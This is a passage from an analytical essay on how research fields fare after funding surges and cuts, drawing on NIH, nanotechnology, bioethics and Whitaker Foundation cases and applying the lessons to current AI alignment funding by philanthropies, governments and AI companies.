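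The way Hicks and colleagues chose the two groups also affects the comparison. They counted people as funded if they had written at least two of the program's papers, or one of them and many others in the same journals. People who qualify by writing for the same program are likely to have written with one another. People in the comparison group only had to publish often in the same journals, and a few turned out to be neuroscientists or writers of news stories. The rule for the funded group also left out many people who wrote one funded paper and moved on, who are the most important people to count in a study of survival.

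The timing also casts doubt on the effect of the money. Allowing for publication delay, Hicks and colleagues estimate that the community formed around 2008 to 2010. New research awards began to rise rapidly only in 2011, and the number of active awards peaked in 2014. The small early grants may have had most of the effect, or the foundation may have funded a community that was already forming.

These results don't show whether the field lasted. The data end in 2018, when the program was still winding down, and papers from that year mostly report research from 2015 or 2016. The networks were also cumulative, so two people who wrote together in 2009 were still linked in 2018 even if both had left the subject. Because cumulative networks never lose links, an evaluator trying to detect a decline would have to build a new network for each period from that period's papers alone.

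Two other gaps make it harder to judge whether the field survived. The data did not include funding sources for papers outside the program, so Hicks and colleagues could not tell who else was funding the work. They also asked 80 funded researchers to describe their work, to find out whether microbiologists and building scientists had mixed. Only 30 answered, and Hicks and colleagues could not reliably classify the rest from their publications, so they dropped the question.

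The four evaluators were not fully independent of the program. They worked at the University of California, Davis, which had received seven of its awards. Two of them, Coil and Eisen, had also co-written *microBEnet* (Bik, Coil and Eisen, 2014), about an online network created to nurture the same field. The evaluators published their data and code, so others could repeat the study. The program has now been closed for several years, so a repeat could use papers that the foundation did not pay for.

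### Nanotechnology after its first peak

Funding under the National Nanotechnology Initiative fell by a quarter between FY2010 and FY2016, then rose again. Those years are a partial test of what happens when a field's funding declines, but not when it stops. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who did not rely on the keyword alone to find nanotechnology papers.

They found no decline in the number of papers. The table shows the totals for three years and the share published in each category of journal. The shares add up to more than 100% because many journals belong to several categories.

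| Year | Papers | Chemistry | Materials science | Physics | Biology | Nanotechnology journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 98,427 | 36% | 34% | 39% | 8% | 28% |
| 2012 | 149,950 | 42% | 37% | 33% | 8% | 24% |
| 2017 | 216,459 | 44% | 37% | 28% | 8% | 21% |

The share of papers in specialized nanotechnology journals fell from 28% to 21%, although the number of papers in them rose by 62%. Someone who followed only those journals would have underestimated the field's growth, because researchers were publishing a growing share of the work elsewhere. The number of papers outside both these categories and engineering more than tripled, from 9,012 to 30,490. These papers appeared in journals on subjects such as optics, polymers, energy and pharmacology.

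This looks like absorption, and the evidence is strongest for chemistry, whose share rose the most. Materials science's share rose a little early on and then held steady. The evidence for medicine is weaker. Biology's share did not change, so its number of papers grew only as fast as the total. Wang and colleagues found that the fast-growing topics between 2013 and 2017 were mostly batteries, catalysts and two-dimensional materials, and noted that few were biological.

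Some of the growth comes from the method, because the database added journals over time and Wang and colleagues added search terms that had mostly become popular recently. They reported that the new terms added less than 10% to the parts of the search they checked, far too little to account for a doubling.

A more serious problem is that the total includes papers from the whole world. Between 2007 and 2017, papers with American authors rose by 59%, while the total rose by 120%. By 2017 China published the most, and Saudi Arabia had gone from 58 papers to 3,496. Other governments paid for much of this work, so the world total can't show that American researchers kept publishing with less American money. American output did keep rising, though more slowly toward the end.

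Official advisers have drawn opposite conclusions from nanotechnology's success. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called the field "fully established" in government and industry and recommended ending or substantially revising the law behind the initiative (PCAST, 2023). The council also said in its briefing slides that gaps in basic research were no longer the main concern. Two years later, the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) argued that the country was still in the early stages of reaping returns and that the government still had to coordinate the work. Both positions are compatible with the same facts about research, but they differ on whether a field that has spread into others still needs its own program.

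Describing a field as absorbed can also overstate what its funding achieved. Many of the chemists who took up the nanotechnology label were making nanometer-sized particles before 2000, and if they still are, they may only be continuing their earlier work. To find out whether the initiative created anything lasting, an evaluator would have to follow people. The former staff and students of the government's multidisciplinary nanotechnology centers would make a good fixed list, since Wang and colleagues note that the money for most of those centers has ended. The evaluator could check whether physicists and biologists who met at a center still write papers together, and whether the students hold jobs that span disciplines.

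### Small fields and the missing failures

Small fields are easier to trace back to particular funders. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied several for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He chose cases that resembled the young field of AI risk research and had good written histories. His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, and that they often work.

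Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most thorough case. He estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of this went to two institutes. One, the Kennedy Institute, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. A required course needs a teacher every year, which gives a university a reason to pay for one after the foundations leave. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its funders, but he also credits luck. American doctors had neglected the subject, so courts and government commissions turned to the bioethicists when they needed experts.

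Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, also gained permanent posts. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs at leading law schools in the 1980s, and other schools felt pressure to start their own. Of 33 economics students the foundation supported through law degrees, 16 found academic posts. Geriatrics is harder to judge. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation, its main private funder, had made 560 grants in the field, worth $451 million, and had helped get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams. The field grew, but while the foundation was still funding it, nobody could tell how much of that growth would last.

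Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, grew very little. Companies had preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and the time Muehlhauser wrote. He found that its supporters, like Drexler's, courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. He is unsure how much this mattered, since doubts about whether either idea could work might be the whole explanation. Philanthropists kept both fields going for decades, so a field's survival, even for fifty years, doesn't show that it can last without them.

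Muehlhauser warns that he looked at these cases quickly, apart from bioethics, and he spent under ten hours on the legal movement that included law and economics. A larger problem is that his search drew on earlier Open Philanthropy work, including a list of cases linked from its *Philanthropy's Success Stories*. As with DARPA's programs, few people write histories of the failures, so his cases can show that the usual methods sometimes work, but not how often.

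Larger samples can have the same fault. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 major fields. All of them survived long enough to become major, so a funder can't learn from the study how many powerful new methods produced no field.

Snodin and Kinniment included two failures among their ten fields, but found it hard to identify others that had made some progress and then stalled. The eight successes took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work on the technology to the point where the field could sustain itself. That figure is too low because it leaves out the two failures, which had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years. Only one of the ten fields succeeded in under 16 years. The sample is small and the dates are matters of judgment, but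 the usual five-year program would end long before most of these fields could sustain themselves.

An evaluator can reduce survivorship bias by starting from a funder's records instead of from known fields. Sloan, for example, publishes a database of its grants by program. The evaluator could take every program a foundation opened in one decade, including forgotten ones, make a fixed list of the people each program paid, and apply the same test to every list.

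## Funding designs meant to soften boom and bust

Much of the trouble after the NIH doubling came from how fast the money grew and how much of each later budget the new grants tied up. Funders can change both, and economists, agencies and foundations have proposed or tried several ways to do so.

### Growing slowly toward a larger field

Freeman and Van Reenen base their case for gradual growth on a model that economists first used for factories and machines. When demand rises, firms buy equipment quickly until they have enough, then cut back to replacing what wears out. Freeman and Van Reenen apply the same idea to scientists:

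K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t−1)

K(t) is the number of scientists doing research in year t, I(t) is the number who enter that year, and δ is the share who leave each year, for example by retiring. The model also assumes that the disruption from growth rises faster than growth itself, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

Suppose a field has 100 scientists, 5% leave each year, and a funder wants to grow it to 150. The field needs 5 entrants a year to stay at 100 and 7.5 to stay at 150. The table compares reaching 150 in five years with reaching it in twenty.

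| Year | Scientists, five-year path | Entrants | Scientists, twenty-year path | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 15 | 102.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 17 | 112.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 150 | 7.5 | 115 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 21 | 150 | 7.5 | 150 | 7.5 |

On the fast path, openings for newcomers fall by 56% in year 6, although the field has lost no posts. Someone who began a doctorate in year 2 would probably graduate after the drop. On the slow path, openings fall by 24%, and only after twenty years. If disruption is proportional to the square of each year's change, it totals 5 × 10², or 500, on the fast path and 20 × 2.5², or 125, on the slow path.

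The fast path provides more work over the twenty years, 2,900 scientist-years against 2,525 on the slow path. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that they leave out most of the benefit of getting findings earlier, though they expect rising costs to outweigh it eventually. In their article for Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that a sharp increase in funding is sometimes better.

A sudden jump would also be best if most of the cost of expanding were fixed, meaning that it did not depend on how many people joined. If each year of expansion in the example cost an extra 25 for planning and recruitment, however small the expansion, the two paths would cost the same. If the extra cost were higher than 25, the fast path would be cheaper. Freeman and Van Reenen doubt that fixed costs dominate in research as a whole, but such costs could matter more in a small field that needs one expensive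 instrument before anyone can start.

To slow growth down, Freeman and Van Reenen want governments to set a target for research spending as a share of national income instead of aiming to double the budget. Suppose an economy of $20 trillion grows by 4% a year in money terms, and its government decides to raise basic research from 0.2% to 0.3% of national income over ten years. The research budget would grow by 8.3% a year for those ten years and by 4% a year afterwards. The NIH's budget growth, by comparison, dropped from 15% to 3% in one year.

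A fixed ratio of research spending to national income does not bind a legislature that votes on the budget every year, and following it would lower spending in a recession. Countries can also miss such a target. The European Union adopted one of 3% for public and private research together, but in 2005 its large members were still far below the American level of 2.6%.

Sampat also favors gradual, long-run growth but doubts that better timing would be enough. By his account, the NIH budget has grown a thousandfold in real terms since the Second World War, but little has been learned about how best to spend it. He wants part of any future increase to pay for experiments on how research is funded, possibly including randomized trials of peer review.

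### Bridges and tapers

A bridge grant keeps a laboratory's staff in work between one grant and the next. Freeman and Van Reenen propose adding a small overhead payment to research grants, which universities would have to put into a stabilization fund and spend when budgets level off. If a university received $100 million a year in grants during five years of growth, a 2% payment would build up $10 million, enough to run 40 laboratories for six months at $500,000 a year each.

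The fund would work much less well in a general contraction. If 150 of the university's laboratories lost their grants at once, the $10 million would last about seven weeks. Paying into the fund would also leave less money for research during the growth years. Freeman and Van Reenen say that current evidence makes it hard to predict how this idea would turn out, or their other suggestion of diverting some of the tax credits for company research into a fund for basic research.

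The best argument for bridge funding is indirect. Tham and colleagues found lasting departures after short funding gaps, but they did not study a program that filled the gaps. Because some staff left as soon as the money became uncertain, a university would probably have to promise bridge funding before the old grant ran out.

A taper spreads the end of a program over several years. By the same squared-cost rule, closing 100 posts at once costs 10,000 units, while closing 25 a year for four years costs 2,500. The BRAIN Initiative's supplement did the opposite, more than doubling in its last year and then stopping. A taper gives people time to find other work or another funder, but it can't make other funders interested, and the best staff may leave as soon as they see the schedule.

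### Longer grants

Longer grants delay the next competition for funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical scientists, extended its awards from five years to seven. In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant that lasted longer but provided less money, partly to keep laboratories from losing support abruptly.

An earlier study found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced more highly cited papers than comparable NIH grantees, and also more papers that few people cited, which suggests that they took more risks. But the Hughes awards were larger, longer and less restrictive. To separate the effects of these features, Myers and Tham (*Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023) ran a survey experiment. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and analyzed 4,175 responses.

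In the first part, each professor imagined winning a grant of $100,000 to $2 million that lasted two to ten years, with the size and length chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list that included working faster, taking more risks and starting in new directions. They put less emphasis on speed when grants were longer. Longer grants also made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured professors, who may face a review before a long grant pays off. All the effects were small, as changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% moved the share who chose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

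The second part measured how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. Each professor saw a shorter grant with a stated amount and a longer one with the amount left blank, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. On average, professors would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for an additional year. Excluding the 10% of respondents most willing to trade lowered the average to about $34,000.

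The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3% of the people contacted finished it, although respondents closely resembled the others in publications and funding. The low value they placed on extra time still makes sense for anyone who has to pay staff. A laboratory that spends $200,000 a year on staff will use up an $800,000 grant in four years, even if the funder allows seven, so extra time protects those jobs only if it comes with extra money.

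Larger awards have not reduced the pressure to apply either. In 2001 the White House budget office worried that scientists funded by the NSF spent too much time writing proposals, so the NSF made its awards larger. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, between 1997 and 2006 the average award grew by 72% and the number of awards by 13%, but the number of proposals grew by 58%. The success rate fell from 30% to 21%, and successful scientists had to write more proposals for each award.

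### Paying for several years at once

An agency can also pay for all the years of a grant when it makes the award, so the holder doesn't depend on each year's appropriation. This frees future budgets from commitments to existing grants, which caused much of the shortage after the NIH budget doubled. But while the agency changes over, it still has to finish paying for its older grants.

The hypothetical agency normally starts 25 four-year grants a year and supports 100 laboratories. The following happens if it switches completely in one year while its budget stays level.

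| Year after the switch | New grants | Laboratories supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 81 |
| 2 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 19 | 63 |
| 4 | 25 | 63 |
| 5 | 25 | 81 |
| 6 | 25 | 94 |
| 7 | 25 | 100 |

New grants return to normal in the fourth year, but by then the agency has made 37 or 38 fewer awards and more than a third of the laboratories have lost their support.

After the change, new awards respond much less sharply to budget changes. A 10% cut would reduce them by 10%, compared with 40% when the agency pays year by year. If the budget doubled and then stayed level, the agency would start 50 grants every year, with no drop after the first. Switching disrupts new awards least during a surge. If the agency switched in the year its budget doubled, it would start 31 grants that year and more in each of the next three, so new awards would never fall below their old level.

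The NIH made only a partial switch, while its budget was level. In 2025 it told its institutes to pay in full for half of their remaining awards that year. *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (Mesa, 2025) compares the year's new neuroscience awards with the average for the previous nine years. The Transmitter later described the 37% as a fall from 2024, but Mesa's counts give a smaller one. New awards fell from 1,013 to 816 at the neurology institute and from 820 to 427 at the mental health institute, a combined fall of 32%.

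Mesa attributes the decline largely to the new policy but does not estimate how much of it the policy caused. The AAMC estimates that the share of new NIH project grants paid in full up front rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. If every grant lasts four years, the average new grant used 1.3 years of funding in 2024 and 1.75 years in 2025, so the same sum would start 26% fewer grants. By this rough calculation, the policy could explain about four-fifths of the 32% fall, provided the two neuroscience institutes used it as much as the rest of the NIH did.

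The policy may not have caused the fall in new awards. They fell by nearly half at the mental health institute and by a fifth at the neurology institute, and a policy applied evenly would not produce such a difference. By late March, before the policy existed, the two institutes had already made 77% fewer new awards since January 20 than usual, according to The Transmitter's *Newly awarded NIH grants for neuroscience lag* (2025). That delay can't by itself explain the lower total for the year, because the NIH went on to spend nearly its whole budget. But it left staff little time, and an official at the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Mesa that renewals are quicker to process than new awards.

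The number of scientists who won R01 grants across the NIH fell by 24%, from 7,720 to 5,885, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. That is close to the 26% in the rough calculation. The share of applicants who won fell by seven percentage points both for scientists within ten years of their degree and for established scientists.

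Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, called the policy "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH." In the example, this is true only during the changeover, when the agency supports fewer laboratories for the same money. Because Congress has capped the practice, new awards should recover gradually as fewer older grants need yearly payments.

A scientist whose grant is funded in full at the start is safe from a smaller appropriation the next year, but the agency can still end the grant. The Congressional Research Service counted $539 million that the government had committed to NIH grants but not yet paid out when it terminated them.

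### Jobs that outlast a grant

Several designs try to protect careers instead of projects. A 2005 National Academy of Sciences report recommended that the NIH give postdocs more money for their own research, and the next year the agency created its Pathway to Independence award. The award pays for up to two more years as a postdoc and, once a university has hired the winner, up to three years in their own laboratory.

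The award helps a winner compete for a post, but does little to increase the number of posts. If 300 postdocs want 100 jobs, giving 30 of them an award changes who gets the jobs but not how many there are, unless some universities create a post to attract an award holder. The award's effect on careers is also hard to measure, because reviewers choose people who were already likely to succeed. After three years, the new professor has to compete for ordinary grants.

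Other proposals would limit how much of a professor's salary can come from grants. Bruce Alberts and colleagues, whose 2014 paper on the flaws of biomedical research Sampat cites, are among the scientists who want universities to pay more of these salaries. If a professor costs $200,000 a year, the university must find $60,000 when grants can pay 70%, but $140,000 when they can pay only 30%. A limit would therefore slow hiring in a surge and leave fewer people at risk of losing their funding when it ended. The added expense for universities would vary widely. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors in all fields drew an average of about $25,000 of their $157,000 salary from sources that could end, but medical schools often expect far more.

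If the NIH suddenly imposed a strict limit on how much salary scientists can draw from grants, the limit could cause the layoffs it was meant to prevent, so the NIH would have to phase it in. Such a limit may reduce universities' incentive to expand, but it doesn't keep applications in line with the budget. The NSF already limits senior scientists to about two months' salary a year from its grants, and its success rate still fell by nine percentage points between 1997 and 2006.

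Michael Lauer's proposed block grants would limit soft money in another way. In the Statecraft interview, he suggests the grants could pay faculty and staff but not graduate students or postdocs, whom a separate program would support. Universities would also have to pay overhead out of the fixed sum, so adding people would no longer bring in more money.

### The Whitaker Foundation's planned exit

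A funder can also require a university to contribute its own money, which shows how much the university values the field and makes the university less likely to drop it later. The Whitaker Foundation used such matching in biomedical engineering, which includes work on devices such as artificial hearts and medical scanners.

The engineer Uncas Whitaker left the money for the Whitaker Foundation, established in 1975. Its founding papers suggested that trustees spend the whole endowment within 40 years of his death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise*. The trustees chose to finish by 2006. In the 1990s they raised yearly spending from $14 million to $60–70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The argument for gradual growth implies that this was a bad plan, because spending would rise steeply and then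 fall to zero.

In Semiconductor Digest's *RISING BIOENGINEERING STAR LURED*, a foundation official defended spending everything, saying the foundation could have far more impact that way than by "trickling" the money out. The foundation then had about $400 million. If it had paid out 5% a year to last indefinitely, as many foundations do, the field would have received about $20 million a year.

Much of the money went into things that universities would keep. According to BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*, Boston University won a $14 million Whitaker award in 2001 and added $18 million of its own. The university used the money to help pay for a building and laboratories and to hire 12 professors, who also held appointments in eight other departments. It had to finish all of this within five years. If each professor cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the whole award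 would cover the 12 professors for less than six years. After the award ended in June 2006, their pay depended on the university and any grants they won.

Rich universities can meet matching requirements more easily, and a university can count toward its match a building it would have put up anyway. The foundation also reserved its largest awards for places that already led the field, so Boston's later success doesn't show what the money would have done at a weaker university.

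The results for the field as a whole are better evidence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the foundation with spurring 30 biomedical engineering departments. The total number of these departments almost tripled in the decade before the foundation closed, to about 75, though student interest and advances in biology also contributed. A department with undergraduates has a reason to keep its professors after a donor leaves, because it still has students to teach.

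The foundation closed when the NIH budget had stopped growing. The Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* quoted one observer who feared a "tremendously chilling effect on biomedical research". But the NIH had had an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering since 2002, and the institute's 2006 budget of nearly $297 million was more than four times what Whitaker had spent in a year. The institute's director said the foundation had nurtured the field "beyond its nascent period".

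Grants for individual scientists were harder to replace than grants for departments. Anderson's *Whitaker F'dn awards to end* reports that the last round of research awards gave 44 young scientists a little over $10 million, or about $230,000 each. The foundation's staff expected universities to miss these grants the most, since few other funders would support a new professor with no record in the field.

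Whitaker's planned exit was a success, but others are harder to judge. The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust gave more than $325 million to 92 biomedical research programs over ten years and then closed, as its founder had wanted. The National Academies' *Outcomes of the Research Program Grants* found that nearly every recipient had spent the money as proposed, but the committee could not assess what the research had achieved.

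## What carries over to AI alignment funding

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, prevent harmful side effects, and keep the systems under human control. Some of it studies today's models, and some looks for methods that would still work on much more capable ones. Outside the AI companies, the field depends heavily on a few private donors, as biomedical engineering once depended on the Whitaker Foundation.

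### What funders spend and what they have promised

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone committed $351 million, about seven times Ord's upper estimate. The two figures cover somewhat different work, but the growth is large enough to count as a targeted funding surge.

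Even one funder's total for one year is uncertain. A page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, notes that Coefficient's public database shows only $324.3 million for its whole AI fund in 2025. The table gives recent sums for the main funders. The figures for Macroscopic Ventures and Longview come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted 89 recipients by subject. The figure for Schmidt Sciences comes from *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025).

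| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed in 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in grants, early in its program | AI model safety and three other areas |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned for 2026 | All its giving |
| Longview | More than $60 million in 2025 | Money it directed |
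| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million in 2025 | AI, 86% of its total |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment research |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 for 27 projects | Foundational research on AI safety |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the Alignment Project. The British government's AI Security Institute runs that project with Canadian and Australian agencies, charities and companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

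AI companies rarely say how much they spend on alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports one of the few figures, Anthropic's own estimate for a single week in 2026. (Compute is processing power, the main material cost of AI research.) Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and development, a share assumed here only for illustration, and the 6% figure held all quarter, safety work would have used about $300 million of computing in three months. Coefficient's commitments for all of 2025 were only slightly larger.

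Much more money has been announced than spent. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and pledged in March 2026 to distribute $1 billion within a year. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the foundation's head of AI resilience, writes that it expects to put $25 billion into resilience and life sciences in the years ahead. Alignment will get only part of this because, according to the foundation, resilience also covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people, and its model safety area pays for testing and industry standards as well as research.

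Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its recent stock market listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, and gives the labor market as an example of what the fund might address.

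Alignment researchers therefore can't count on these pledges when they budget. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If 1% of that reached alignment, it would exceed everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025, but the field might get very little if donors prefer global health. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* (Spear's) quotes the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright, who was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed".

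### Switching and relabeling

The conditions for researchers to switch into alignment are present. The Alignment Project's 60 awards drew more than 800 applications, from fields as far from computer science as economics and cognitive science. But the awards averaged about £450,000, and Myers estimated that it takes roughly $4 million to change 30% of a biomedical scientist's work. This suggests that most winners will work on alignment with methods they already use.

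Moving into alignment may be easier than moving into a new area of biology, however. A mathematician who takes up alignment doesn't need a new laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* can supply cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. The project also offers grant holders an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. This helps newcomers learn what the field already knows, which money alone wouldn't do.

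Researchers can also easily relabel their work, because funders use several broad names for overlapping research. Schmidt Sciences called its first program AI Safety Science, but its 2026 call is for the "Science of Trustworthy AI", and the OpenAI Foundation uses the term "resilience". A computer scientist who already studies why image classifiers fail could apply under any of these names. As with the chemist's platinum particles, the description would be accurate, but the research might not change.

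A second difficulty, which had no close equivalent in nanotechnology, is that the same work can make a model both safer and more profitable. Alignment researchers want models that follow instructions reliably, and customers will pay more for them. Anthropic gives this overlap as its reason for keeping safety research in the company. The 6% figure therefore depends on how the company separates safety research from other work, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such measurements, which would help only if companies applied the same definition each time. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which could make the definition harder to broaden.

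A research direction can also survive after its name falls out of use. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field's research directions and finds that they rarely just die. More often, another direction absorbs them or they fade into the background. Its charts count the events its compiler collected, so they can't show how much work each direction involved.

### Grant-funded jobs and a few large donors

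Nonprofit research groups employ many of the people who work on alignment outside companies and universities. They have no tuition income, so they depend on soft money even more than medical schools do. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, has raised more than $30 million to expand (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). That money comes from several donors, so its staff are better protected if one withdraws.

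University grants have the same weakness. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call offers up to $5 million for one to three years. A doctoral student hired in the first year of such a grant would need two or three more years of support after it ended. Unlike the Whitaker awards, these grants fund research projects, so they give a university little reason to create a permanent post.

Concentration is clearest among the donors. Coefficient's commitments were about ten times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants, so a change in Coefficient's priorities would affect most of the field. Few people decide where its money goes. According to the Manifund page, 43 of Coefficient's 119 grantmaking staff work on AI-focused teams, or about $8 million of the 2025 commitments per person. If the budget tripled and the teams didn't grow, each person would have to place about $24 million a year. The quickest way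 to do that would be to enlarge grants to organizations they already know, as the NIH did during its doubling.

Companies also influence which subjects get funded. *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion about a joint funding call on the safety of many interacting AI agents, lists Google DeepMind among the funders and a Google DeepMind paper among the three that inspired the call. A company that builds agents knows a lot about their dangers, but researchers who see the problem differently may find it harder to win this money.

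### Promises and sudden withdrawals

Funders of alignment have the same reasons to exaggerate as advocates of brain simulation had. The UK institute writes that one of its projects "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems", although none of the institute's awards exceeds £1 million. The project, led by a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. It could succeed without producing any result that bears on superintelligence, and nobody has agreed on a test for whether a result does. The genome project, by contrast, could measure its progress by counting the bases it had sequenced.

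Donors' forecasts may be the more damaging exaggeration. Estimates of future AI philanthropy run from $37 billion to $100 billion a year, and like the estimate of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market, they cover much more than the field that hopes to benefit. A research group that hires in 2027 because it expects some of this money would have to lay people off if the money went elsewhere. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, so the first real evidence on their giving is still some months off.

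The field has already had several sudden withdrawals. The scientists who lost the BRAIN supplement had ten years' notice, but private donors can stop much faster. On February 7, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals for AI tools that help people forecast and reason. Eighteen days later, it announced in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The call was on a related subject, but Coefficient Giving is also the largest donor to alignment.

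Government programs have also been uncertain. When the UK institute announced its 60 awards, it promised that applications for the next round would open "this summer". The institute now says on its program page that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. Any researcher who spent the spring preparing an application for the next round had no call to submit it to.

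Much alignment funding comes from the effective altruism movement, and one of the movement's leading backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity connected to the movement, told the Associated Press that its members had learned from this not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Organizations can avoid this only if there are enough other funders, and some of the smaller ones are unstable. The body that managed the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and charities, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

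### Where the comparison breaks down

A private donor doesn't have to spend its money by the end of the fiscal year. It can save in good years, promise a grant for seven years and announce gradual cuts in advance, all of which are difficult or impossible for the NIH. Alignment funders could therefore avoid much of the shortage that followed the doubling of the NIH's budget.

Their wealth, however, increasingly depends on the price of AI companies' shares. Anthropic's fund will amplify this, because the board can add 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise could increase the fund's stake from 5% to 7%, worth $157.5 billion, more than twice its starting value. A 50% fall would leave it with $37.5 billion. AI companies would probably also hire less after such a fall, so researchers who lost their grants would have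 fewer jobs to move to.

This dependence also raises doubts about alignment researchers' independence, since they often study the products of the companies whose shares fund them. Coefficient's founders moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. In October 2026, Coefficient said that it and its partner Good Ventures would by default give a malaria charity any equity they get from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. This removes a direct financial interest, but grant recipients may still hesitate to criticize a company whose employees are likely to be major donors.

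AI companies also compete for the same people. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to KSL, while the professors in Myers and Tham's survey earned $157,000 on average. A nonprofit that offers more to keep a researcher may pay more for the same work, as Freeman and Van Reenen warned. A researcher who joins a company to work on alignment stays in the field and may do more there. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research* argues that companies are well placed for work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outside researchers can explore a wider range of ideas. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labor, but the argument suggests that donors should not pay outsiders to repeat what companies already do.

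Some alignment funding pays for computing, so a funding cut does not necessarily lead to job losses. A team that spends $600,000 a year on three salaries and $400,000 on computing could lose 40% of its budget without dismissing anyone, although the three would get less done. A surge in funding can also be spent on computing without waiting years for new researchers to be trained.

AI systems may further reduce the number of new posts a surge needs. During the week for which Anthropic estimated its safety share, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research computing, though the estimate doesn't show how much of the safety work the AI did. The economist Li Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft of a paper on safety spending, then checked the output himself. If this becomes normal, the shortage will be of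 people who can choose a good question and spot a wrong answer. Checking is a particular problem in alignment, where researchers may rely on a model while trying to find out whether such models can be trusted. The number of experienced reviewers would then limit how fast the field could grow, and a funder can't train them quickly.

### Growing slowly when time may be short

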